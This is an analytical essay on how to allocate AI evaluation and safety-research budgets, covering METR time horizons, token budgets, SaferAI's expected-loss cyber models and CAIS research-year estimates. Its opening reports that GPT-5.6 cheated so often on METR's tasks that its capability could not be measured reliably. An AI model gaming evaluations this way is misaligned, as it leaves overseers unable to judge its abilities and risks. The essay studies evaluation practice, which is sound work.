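METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Its standard method gives 11.3 hours, which would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The third value is close to Bova's danger threshold of 291 hours and differs from the first by more than 4.5 doublings, a larger gap than cutting three-quarters of the budget caused in the five-level example.

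Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, much as if it had been unable to afford the hardest tasks. METR then had to extrapolate the curve, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but an allocation score that used METR's standard figure of 11.3 hours would not have reflected any of this uncertainty.

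### Equal spending on unequal tests

Giving every system the same number of tokens leaves the test incomplete for models that are still improving when they reach the limit, even though it seems fair. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) explained that a score at one fixed token budget gives testers most of the information they need if performance levels off early, but becomes less useful if performance keeps rising.

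A small budget doesn't always put the newest system at a disadvantage. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the layout of analog circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none, so the test didn't show what the weaker agent might have done with more time. Testers therefore can't correct for a limit by adding a standard bonus to the scores of recent models.

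Test results also depend on how a system uses its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same token total, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HealthBench, splitting the tokens raised the average result from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts, because each attempt ended before they could finish the work.

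Equal amounts of money are no easier to compare. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the cost of one complete benchmark run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard varies by four orders of magnitude, so the money for one of the most expensive runs would pay for thousands of the cheapest.

### When old scores set new budgets

These errors get worse if testers use the scores to divide the next budget. Suppose a tester screens two systems with 2 million tokens per task and gives the one with the higher success rate a full test with 50 million.

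| System | Success with 2 million tokens | Success with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 12% |

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that an improvement like A's could carry a model over a risk threshold. But B does better in the screening, so B gets the full test and nobody sees A reach 30%. The tester's records now show 5% for A and 12% for B, which favours B again in the next round.

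More small-budget trials would not solve the problem. A thousand of them would confirm A's 5% very precisely, and optstop would end the testing. Thompson sampling wouldn't help either, because the tester would grow steadily more certain of a number that is a poor measure of A's full ability.

Bova and colleagues describe a similar danger on a larger scale. If evaluators watch only for a distant threshold, they won't see systems approaching it. They may then spend too little on tests, or even cut them, because they believe the threshold is still far away. This is an inference from a model, not a finding from a testing organisation's records, but the incentive is plausible because a low score makes it easy to argue for spending the money elsewhere.

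### Whether tiers and cost curves are enough

One reply is that testers already have two remedies. They can test in tiers, as EU regulation also does, running low-budget tests on everything and higher-budget tests where the first results justify them. They can also publish curves that show performance at every budget instead of one.

Tiered testing has worked well for ranking. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers could cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same order of models. The same article calls agent evaluations messier. Still, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend both to start solving tasks at smaller budgets and to score higher at large ones. A low-budget screening should therefore often pick the right system for closer study, and cases like A and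 B may be uncommon.

However, ranking systems on one test is the easiest part of the allocation. To decide whether a system has crossed a threshold, a tester needs to know its level, and the screening could give a result of 2 hours for a system that can manage 14. Comparisons between risk areas are also unreliable, because a low-budget medical test may show nearly everything a model can do while a low-budget hacking test shows only part of it.

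Cost curves, which plot score against budget, address these problems more directly. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on the model's capability. Testers need no extra runs to draw the curve, because they can read the results for smaller budgets from the runs at the largest one. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which further increases no longer help a model solve harder tasks.

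Testers can sometimes afford the largest budget. AISI's hacking runs cost an average of about $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, less than the price of one of the software flaws that Canal was pricing. But AISI expects week-long tasks to need billions of tokens, and outside testers who get four days with a model may be limited by time rather than money.

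A curve also goes out of date. A limit for FrontierMath based on the two oldest models in AISI's study would have cut off the later ones. Testers whose budget doesn't reach the top of a curve have to predict it, which is difficult from a single run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the first 5% to 20% of runs by AI research agents and asked them to forecast the rest. Neither did better than assuming the score would stay the same. Progress came in steps separated by long flat stretches, during which the models predicted gains that didn't occur.

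Several runs of the same task helped the models more when ranking tasks by their remaining room for improvement. The measure of how well GPT-5.6 Sol did this rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. That is good evidence for tiered testing, provided that testers promote tasks by their remaining room for improvement instead of their current score. But a first tier of eight runs, each stopping at a fifth of the full budget, uses 60% more budget than one complete run.

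A warning sign that is easier to obtain is the share of failures that happened because the budget ran out, which evaluators already know and could publish next to every score. Among attempts that received feedback in AISI's study, running out of budget accounted for 39% of failures on TerminalBench and about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In most of the other failures, the model had begun to repeat its answers. A system with many attempts cut off by the budget should get a larger one, even if its score is low. The sign is imperfect because a model may give up on a task that it could solve with better tools or prompts.

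Tiered testing also needs a top tier that is hard enough. METR published a new round of capability tests in November 2026. Reporting the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful. For now, people have to write the hardest tests, and extra compute can't replace their time.

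## Expected loss as a common unit for testing

A funder can't use capability scores alone, even accurate ones, to compare the importance of a hacking test and a biology test, because a 14-hour time horizon and a 52% virology score have no common unit. Expected loss, usually measured in dollars per year, could provide one. In this section, a project is a risk scenario or the test for it.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed attempt in late 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

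expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

### Ransomware against small companies

One of the nine scenarios concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues began with a world where AI gives attackers no useful help.

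They estimated that about 700 groups and individuals attack with ransomware supplied by the gangs they considered, and counted 200 of these as groups of the right size and skill. They assumed that 40% of the 200 target small companies, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

Murray and colleagues had three estimates of the number of attempts per group per year: 150 from the hours that ten people can work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, those two estimates would rise to about 550 and 625, both above 500, the top of the team's plausible range.

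The success rate comes from nine steps, all of which the attackers have to complete. Each probability assumes that they completed the step before.

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% |
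| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per attack. The damage is therefore about $0.8 million, and the expected loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled the ransom payments up to all ransomware criminals. They got roughly $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024.

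### From benchmark scores to dollars

To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Experts then estimated, for example, how many groups would attack if they had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

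Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts who were approached took part. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The group discussed the answers, and each expert could then revise their own.

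The modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation to carry this uncertainty through to the total. They turn each answer into a probability distribution, draw a random value for every factor, multiply the values and repeat this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so if that expert is pessimistic about several factors, the draw reflects that pessimism in all of them.

The human experts covered only the small-company scenario. For the others, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-company scenario, with the following results:

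| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Better AI roughly doubles the most likely loss, but in both rows the high estimate is about 100 to 200 times the low one. The similarity between the $103 million and the earlier $102 million doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure comes from multiplying the most likely value of each factor, and the result can be far from the most likely value of the product. For the nine steps, the simulated experts' most likely values multiply to about 11%, while the most likely overall success rate in the simulation was 1.6%.

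In seven of the nine scenarios, expected loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. Expected loss fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts argued that current tools would hinder the attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. This lowers the average even if AI changes nothing, so part of the fall may be an artefact.

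The model also stops distinguishing between systems once they solve every task, so even a much stronger system gets the losses in the bottom row. AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months would mean that hacking ability has doubled two or three times since October 2025, so the top row is already a poor guide to current systems.

### One unit for unlike risks

The best argument for expected loss is that it allows comparisons that no benchmark score can support. Suppose a biological scenario has a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100,000 people, or ten expected deaths per year. If a funder values preventing a death at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year, about the same as for ransomware against small companies. The funder could rank accidental damage to a factory by an AI system on the same scale. Anyone who finds the ranking absurd can say whether the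 probability, the number of deaths or the dollar value per death is wrong.

Dollar figures can also show that one harm is 10,000 times as bad as another, which a scale from 1 to 5 cannot. An expected-loss calculation has to include how many people a failure affects, which Canada's questionnaire left out in the benefits case. Businesses already use such figures. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), insurers in particular have pushed for financial estimates of cyber risk so that companies can manage it like their other risks.

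The unit has since spread to other AI risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's method to danger thresholds and argues that thresholds for all misuse risks should be based on expected harm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti used expected damage to argue that AI companies should test whether AI can enable moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. If a quarter of these attackers gained that ability, worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, would plausibly cause billions of dollars in added damage per year. In a small survey, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled if this capability became widely available.

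The worms and the ransomware scenario need to be compared with care, because an expected loss depends on how broadly the modeller defines the scenario. Murray and colleagues counted only groups that steal and encrypt data and that get in through software flaws. Without those two restrictions there would be 80 groups instead of ten, and with the other factors unchanged the loss would be about $800 million. The project's score would be eight times as high, although the danger would be the same. Murray and colleagues say they often had to narrow a scenario to make its estimates more accurate. A funder who ranks scenarios by total loss would therefore favour the broadly defined ones.

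### When the riskiest project needs no test

A large expected loss shows that somebody should act, but the best action may not be a test. Suppose that a flaw in an AI system would cause a loss of 1,000, that a full mitigation costs 30, and that a perfect test reveals whether the flaw exists before the developer decides. If the probability of a flaw is 5%, the expected loss is 50, so without a test the developer should pay 30 for the mitigation. With the test, it pays only in the 5% of cases in which there is a flaw, or 1.5 on average. The test saves 28.5, which is its value of information. For a flaw with probability p,

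value of the test = min(1,000p, 30) − 30p

The last column of the table adds an imperfect test, which misses 40% of flaws but never raises a false alarm.

| Probability of flaw | Expected loss without action | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect test | Value of imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Do nothing | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| 3% | 30 | Either | 29.1 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 50 | Mitigate | 28.5 | 9.1 |
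| 50% | 500 | Mitigate | 15 | 0 |

Ranking by expected loss would put the 50% project first, but a perfect test is worth only about half as much there as at 5%, because when danger is that likely, the developer should mitigate without waiting for a test. The imperfect test is worth nothing at 50%, because even after a clean result there would still be a 29% chance of a flaw, and the developer should mitigate anyway. Tests are worth most around 3%, where the developer has no reason to prefer mitigating over not mitigating, or the reverse. A tester would still have to compare these values with the cost of each test to produce an allocation score, as the equal-marginal-value rule requires.

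This assumes that the developer acts on expected losses. If it does nothing until somebody proves that the flaw exists, a perfect test saves an expected 970p, which is 9.7 when the probability of the flaw is 1%, 48.5 at 5% and 485 at 50%. In that case, the test should go to the riskiest project. To calculate the value of a test, a tester therefore needs to know both the model's risks and what the developer would do without a result. A regulator who could require mitigation at 50% would free the testing budget for projects where the choice to mitigate is less clear.

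Murray and colleagues suggest that evaluators use risk models to see where new benchmarks would reduce uncertainty the most. There was no obvious place in their own results, because all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. Knowing any one of them would not have been enough to estimate the total precisely. Even a large reduction in uncertainty doesn't help a developer who would make the same choice afterwards.

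### What benchmark scores leave out

An expected loss needs a probability and a severity, and most safety benchmarks provide neither. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. That share isn't the probability of harm in use, because the test prompts are more common in the benchmark than in real conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

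Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction that multiplies the share of harmful requests a model answers by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, with request shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
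| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The values in the last column follow from the formula. For two categories, the paper instead gives values equivalent to about 11,500 (violence) and 1,200 (sexual content), which do not match the formula and reverse the order of the two categories.

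Refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by 13 percentage points, but exposure differs by a factor of about 800, so a tester who looked only at refusals would miss most of the difference in exposure. Expected loss also depends on how much damage each answer does. If an answer that encourages self-harm did 1,000 times as much damage as an average answer with sexual content, self-harm would be the larger risk, even though it accounts for only 11 answers per million.

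Benchmarks also concentrate on dangers that people already know. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of the 210 as testing for known risks with fixed triggers, and only two as looking for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A model that takes its inputs from these benchmarks will have few numbers for new dangers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle completely new kinds of attack and has difficulty with known attacks that nobody has carried out yet. The baseline number of attackers and attempts would then be zero, so multiplying it to account for AI would still give zero.

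Some of the links between benchmarks and attacks are also weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate how well an AI helps with ransom negotiations, because its cryptography puzzles give a little evidence about the quality of the encryption, but they admit that neither of their benchmarks suits this step. They say it would be useful to link each factor to several benchmarks, but they would then need many more expert estimates.

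*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes replacing some of the guesswork with experiments that measure how much AI helps people do harmful things. Such studies can take months, so researchers would use the results for older AI models to train a statistical model that predicts a new AI model's effect from its benchmark scores. They would run further human studies as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a threshold. This is a sensible way to save money, but the prediction is least reliable for the AI models that differ most from older ones, and testers need it most for those models.

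### Sparse records and disagreeing experts

Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often keep attacks secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to choose between figures that measure different things. Their assumption that 40% of groups both steal and encrypt data comes from a count of attacks with a second form of extortion. Other sources report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Data theft isn't the same as double extortion, but using 83% would raise the number of groups in the model from ten to about 19 and almost double the expected loss.

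Expert judgement adds a larger disagreement. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the total increase due to AI could be more than ten times as high. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. If a funder used human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for another, the first scenario could get the budget because of who made the estimates.

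*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same structure for biological risks as for cyber risks, but finds the evidence too weak to support a numerical estimate. A common unit is of little use if one of the main risks has no estimate. Research to produce one may be justified, since better evidence could change a decision, but expected loss alone can't determine how much to spend on that research.

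### Rare disasters and prices

Even good records can lead to a badly underestimated average if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events cause most of the damage. Suppose that 128 attacks succeed per year, as in the ransomware model, and that each costs $0.8 million, except that one in 1,000 spreads to other companies and costs $1 billion. The average damage is then $1.8 million per attack, more than twice the usual $0.8 million. But the large loss occurs only about once every eight years, so there is a 68% chance that three years of records would not include one.

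Murray and colleagues took most of their baseline from the last two or three years. They suspect that damage per attack has a heavy tail, and they say experts find it hard to estimate such extremes intuitively. They recommend modelling the tail separately and note that some decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that losses exceed a given amount. Some possible disasters are far larger than any on record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a report by Matthew van der Merwe on a catastrophic attack on the US power grid that would cause 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

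Converting harms to dollars requires prices that no incident record contains. In the biological example, lowering the price of a death from $10 million to $1 million cuts the expected loss from $100 million to $10 million, and the ransomware scenario then looks ten times as important. Murray and colleagues avoid this choice by counting only economic damage, although they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and loss of life. This keeps their nine scenarios on one scale, but it may understate the harm of an attack on a water system. Another common unit, the microdoom, avoids pricing smaller harms by counting only existential catastrophe.

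### Risks that share a cause

Expected losses can be added even if the risks are related, provided that no loss is counted twice. Suppose that ten scenarios each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. The total expected loss is $100 million per year, whether or not the scenarios are related. If they are independent, they will almost never all happen in the same year, but if all ten depend on the same jailbreak, there could be a 1% chance of losing $10 billion at once. A government or an insurer would be right to treat these two situations differently.

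Shared causes also distort estimates of a test's value. Finding and fixing that jailbreak could prevent losses in all ten scenarios, but a funder who lists the test under only one will credit it with a tenth of the benefit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that attacks can cascade across connected systems, so a model of one system should account for what happens in others.

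It is also easy to count the same loss twice. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers criminals who steal login details and sell them. Much of the harm occurs when the buyers use the logins for ransomware. A funder who adds this scenario to a general estimate of ransomware losses counts those attacks twice.

A proposal for monitoring AI systems after release shows how hard it is to divide a total among its causes. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected loss and split it among a system's datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

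R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M

An organisation sets a limit for each part. CENTRY then estimates the three risks from the system's behaviour and restricts a component's use when its estimated risk becomes too high. It doesn't measure the loss or the probability of harm directly.

Suppose a medical AI system leaks patient records only if its training data contain them and users can trick the model into repeating them. The expected loss is $1 million per year. Either removing the records or making the model impossible to trick would prevent the whole loss, so each fix is worth $1 million on its own, but doing both is also worth only $1 million. A risk budget might assign $500,000 to the data and $500,000 to the model. These amounts add up to the correct total, but they undervalue whichever fix is made first by half and overvalue the other, which is then worth nothing.

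Banerjee and Raju call the sum an operational device and don't claim that the components are causally independent. The rating procedure assigns interactions to one component or another, and modellers can add separate terms for them. An additive budget may work well enough for deciding which component to restrict during operation. To divide a testing budget, though, testers would need to know how much each test reduces the total loss, given what the other tests have already found.

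### Why publish such uncertain numbers

A discussion of the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised the simpler alternative of asking experts to estimate the total risk directly. Jakub Krys, one of the SaferAI modellers, replied that older research on expert judgement favours breaking an estimate into parts, but acknowledged that this may not apply to their models. He added that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. This second point is strong if the purpose is to choose mitigations, since knowing that half of attacks fail at the step of running malicious code suggests where a defence would help.

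The modellers respond to the shortage of data by pointing out that other dangerous industries also began with little. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants. Murray and colleagues add that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. The precedent supports using expert judgement, but a nuclear plant has no opponent who changes tactics when the safety rules improve. SaferAI's risk models also leave out defenders' responses to AI, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt it faster. They assume, too, that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. If only 10% of attackers could, the added loss due to AI would be much smaller. The modellers say they could include this share as another factor.

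Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but consider the models useful for setting priorities among risks, which is what a testing budget requires. An error that multiplies every scenario's loss by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a tenfold error in only some of them can reverse the order of any two projects whose losses differ by less than a factor of ten. Scenarios that score $100 million and $200 million are therefore effectively tied, whereas a $20 billion scenario would still rank above a $100 million one after a tenfold error, as long as the modellers defined both scenarios equally broadly.

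## Comparing safety research projects by research-years or risk averted

Testing competes for money with safety research, including research into better tests. Expected loss is hard to calculate for research, because a grant pays people who may discover something a developer may one day use, rather than stopping any particular attack. A funder can score a project by counting the research it produces or by estimating how much it eventually lowers the chance of catastrophe. In this section, a project is a piece of safety research or a programme that draws people into such research.

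### A year of research as the unit

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has run courses, prizes and conference events to get more people working on safety. It commissioned models to compare these programmes with each other and with those of other groups. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, on adversarial robustness (making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them) by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. Weights convert other work to this standard.

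| Weight | What it compares | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher type | An hour of this person's work with an hour of a scientist's | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | The person with the average machine-learning researcher | 1 at conference events, about 0.9 to 1.5 in student programmes |
| Relevance | The topic with adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model), 100 for training models not to seek power |
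| Productivity | The person's output now with their peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Timing | Research next year with research this year | 20% less |
| Staying | The chance that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

Each weight is an exchange rate. The 10 for professors means that CAIS would trade ten hours of a scientist's work for one hour of an otherwise similar professor's. For each participant, the model multiplies the weights at every point in a career and adds up the result over 60 years:

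QARYs = ∫ labour × type × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying dt

A programme's benefit is the expected total with it minus the expected total without it. The score is that benefit divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

The subtraction keeps the model from crediting a programme with work that people would have done anyway. In CAIS's prize for detecting trojans, for example, the model assumes that half of the researchers' earlier work was already on trojans and half was on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. After the contest the average rises to 5.15, so the programme gets credit for a difference of 0.1 over the rest of a career, although the research is worth more than 50 times as much.

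### A social event, step by step

CAIS's social event at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, cost $5,200. The model estimates the event's benefit in four steps. The factors in the table follow from the modellers' published subtotals.

| Step | Factor | QARYs so far | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 people attend, and for 60 years the relevance of their work is 0.01 higher | 300 × 60 × 0.01 | 180 | 34,000 |
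| Many are professors, so the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists | × 2.2 | 400 | 77,000 |
| CAIS's own estimate of the gain in relevance, about 0.053, replaces 0.01 | × 5.3 | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Discounting, lower productivity and departures shrink 60 years to about 4.3 | ÷ 14 | 150 | 29,000 |

The total comes to half a QARY per attendee, for about $15 each, counting anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes as an attendee. Some readers of the model found this hard to believe and asked where the gain in relevance came from. The modellers explained that they had asked people with experience of such events, rather than the participants themselves, which topics participants worked on before and after. They had then applied CAIS's weights to the answers.

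A survey might not have helped much. The event would produce a relevance gain of 0.05 if attendees moved half a percent of their work from irrelevant topics to trojans, or if one or two people out of 300 moved all of theirs. The benefit would be zero if nobody changed topics because of the event, and more than twice the published figure if four people did. These cases would be hard to tell apart, even with a careful follow-up, because a few researchers change topics every year for other reasons.

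### From 4.7 to 29,000

The models cover seven real programmes. The last two rows of the table are baselines, in which a funder pays an exceptionally able person to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
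| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist's ability and relevance are both 10, and multiplying them gives 100 QARYs. Discounting within the year and slightly less than peak productivity reduce this to 84.

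The highest score is about 6,000 times the lowest, but the modellers warn against reading much into that. They describe the inputs as first guesses, mostly second-hand and made with little thought. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss theirs, and the model assigns no QARYs to the programme's aims other than safety research. The relevance estimates are even less certain, because two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's benefit by a factor of 1,000. A hypothetical prize for research on models that don't seek power would produce 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojan prize, even with $15,000 less in awards. Most of that difference comes from a relevance weight of 100 that CAIS chose.

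The scores are also averages at one size of budget. Nobody could spend $1 million on socials at NeurIPS, since it would pay for about 190 of them. The model allows a rough marginal calculation for the workshop. With $75,000 less in awards, the workshop would cost $35,000 and still produce 250 QARYs, so the last $75,000 adds only 110. That is about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half of the workshop's average but over eight times what the scientist achieves. A funder choosing only between the awards and the scientist should therefore pay for the awards, but probably not if the funder could run a second cheap workshop elsewhere.

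An extremely high estimate in such a table should be distrusted because it is usually due partly to error. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take estimates like these literally, even if they are unbiased. The median of the seven real programmes is 340. If the errors are typically as large as the true differences between programmes, both measured as ratios, then the best guess for the social is halfway between 340 and 29,000 on a logarithmic scale, or about 3,100. The social would still come first, but its lead over the undergraduate stipends would shrink from a factor of 85 to a factor of nine.

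### Research now or in eight years

A third-year undergraduate who goes on to a PhD will finish in about eight years. How much that person's research is worth today depends on the research discount rate, which is how much less research is worth for each year later it starts.

| Value of research one year later | Value of a research year in eight years | Years then that equal one year now |
|---|---|---|
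| 20% less (the default) | 0.17 | 6 |
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| 20% more | 4.3 | 0.23 |

CAIS chose its default rate because new research fields tend to grow exponentially, and an extra person can shape the direction of a field of three but hardly matters in a field of 300. The modellers think even 30% is plausible. A high rate would also make sense if dangerous AI arrives early. But the most useful safety research may need AI systems and concepts that don't exist yet, in which case a researcher does more good later.

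The first and last rows of the table differ by a factor of 26 for the same student's work. Under the default, adjusting for time, productivity and departures cuts the student programmes' scores by factors of roughly 20 to 70, but the three conference programmes' scores by a factor of only 14. With a very high discount rate, the student group ranks first among the student programmes because some of its members are already doing PhDs. With a very low rate, it ties for last and the undergraduate stipends rank first. The order of the conference programmes never changes, since all three try to influence research immediately.

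Others who use quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) also have to decide how much to discount future research and whose work to count. In a forum discussion of AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research projects, one estimate began at 333 QARYs per $1 million. It fell to 75 after a 20% discount rate, which reduces ten years of work to about 4.5, and after only half of the participants were counted as scientists. A three-year delay before participants start their research would halve it again.

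The discount rate is partly an empirical matter, unlike the relative weight of two harms. Historians of science could check whether early entrants shape a field as strongly as the default implies. But the rate also depends on when AI becomes dangerous, which a funder can only forecast.

### One in a million

The microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. It measures the final outcome, so it can cover research, lobbying and work on entirely different dangers. One published model uses it to estimate what one more person in AI safety achieves. The model assumes that returns to the size of the workforce are logarithmic:

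risk reduction = D × ln n / ln N

Here n is the number of people in the field, N is an ideal number, and D is the reduction in risk that the ideal number would achieve. The next person reduces the risk by about D/(n ln N). The inputs are n = 350, N = 100,000 and D = 20 percentage points, so the model only makes sense for somebody who puts the risk above 20%. The result is 0.2/(350 × 11.5), or about 50 microdooms for one more career, close to the published figure of 49.

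| Change to one input | Microdooms from the next person |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The ideal workforce is 10 million | 35 |
| The field already has 3,500 people | 5 |
| The ideal workforce would achieve 2 points instead of 20 | 5 |

People can roughly count the workforce, but the answer is proportional to D, which nobody can observe. The formula also implies that the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about ten percentage points, which is a very large claim. Their average contribution would then be about 290 microdooms, nearly six times what the next person adds, so a funder who divided the field's total risk reduction by its headcount would badly overrate the next hire.

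Two simpler models accompany this one. In the first, the risk falls linearly by ten percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each extra person averts about 10 microdooms. In the second, the current 350 people together reduce the risk by ten points and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, so the median person averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. All three models support the modest conclusion that one person averts at least one microdoom, but they all depend on the assumption that the field can reduce the risk by ten points or more.

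With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives. At $5,000 per life, roughly the cost at the charities GiveWell recommends, that would be worth $40 million. Estimates of what it costs are much lower. One recent estimate for AI safety is $1.2 million per microdoom, and an older group of papers put the median at $2.5 million once the field had spent $3 billion. Microdooms, unlike research-years, also allow comparison with work outside AI safety. A researcher at Rethink Priorities estimated that a project to speed up food production after a nuclear war would cost about $2.6 million per microdoom, but her 70% interval ran from $22,000 to $27 million, so the closeness of the central figures means very little.

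Supporters like the microdoom because it avoids some philosophical disputes. One person may expect 10²⁰ future people and another 10⁴⁰, yet both can agree on which project averts more microdooms per dollar.

Funders may still disagree about how long the danger will last. Suppose two funders both think that the total risk is 20%, and that a project would remove 1% of the risk for one year. The first believes that all the danger falls in that year, so the project averts 2,000 microdooms. The second believes that the danger is spread evenly over a century, so about 0.2 percentage points of risk fall in that year and the project averts roughly 20 microdooms. They agree about the project itself, but their scores differ by a factor of 100. Funders can correct for this if each of them states how long they expect the danger to last, but a score in microdooms doesn't include that information.

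### Inputs that people can count

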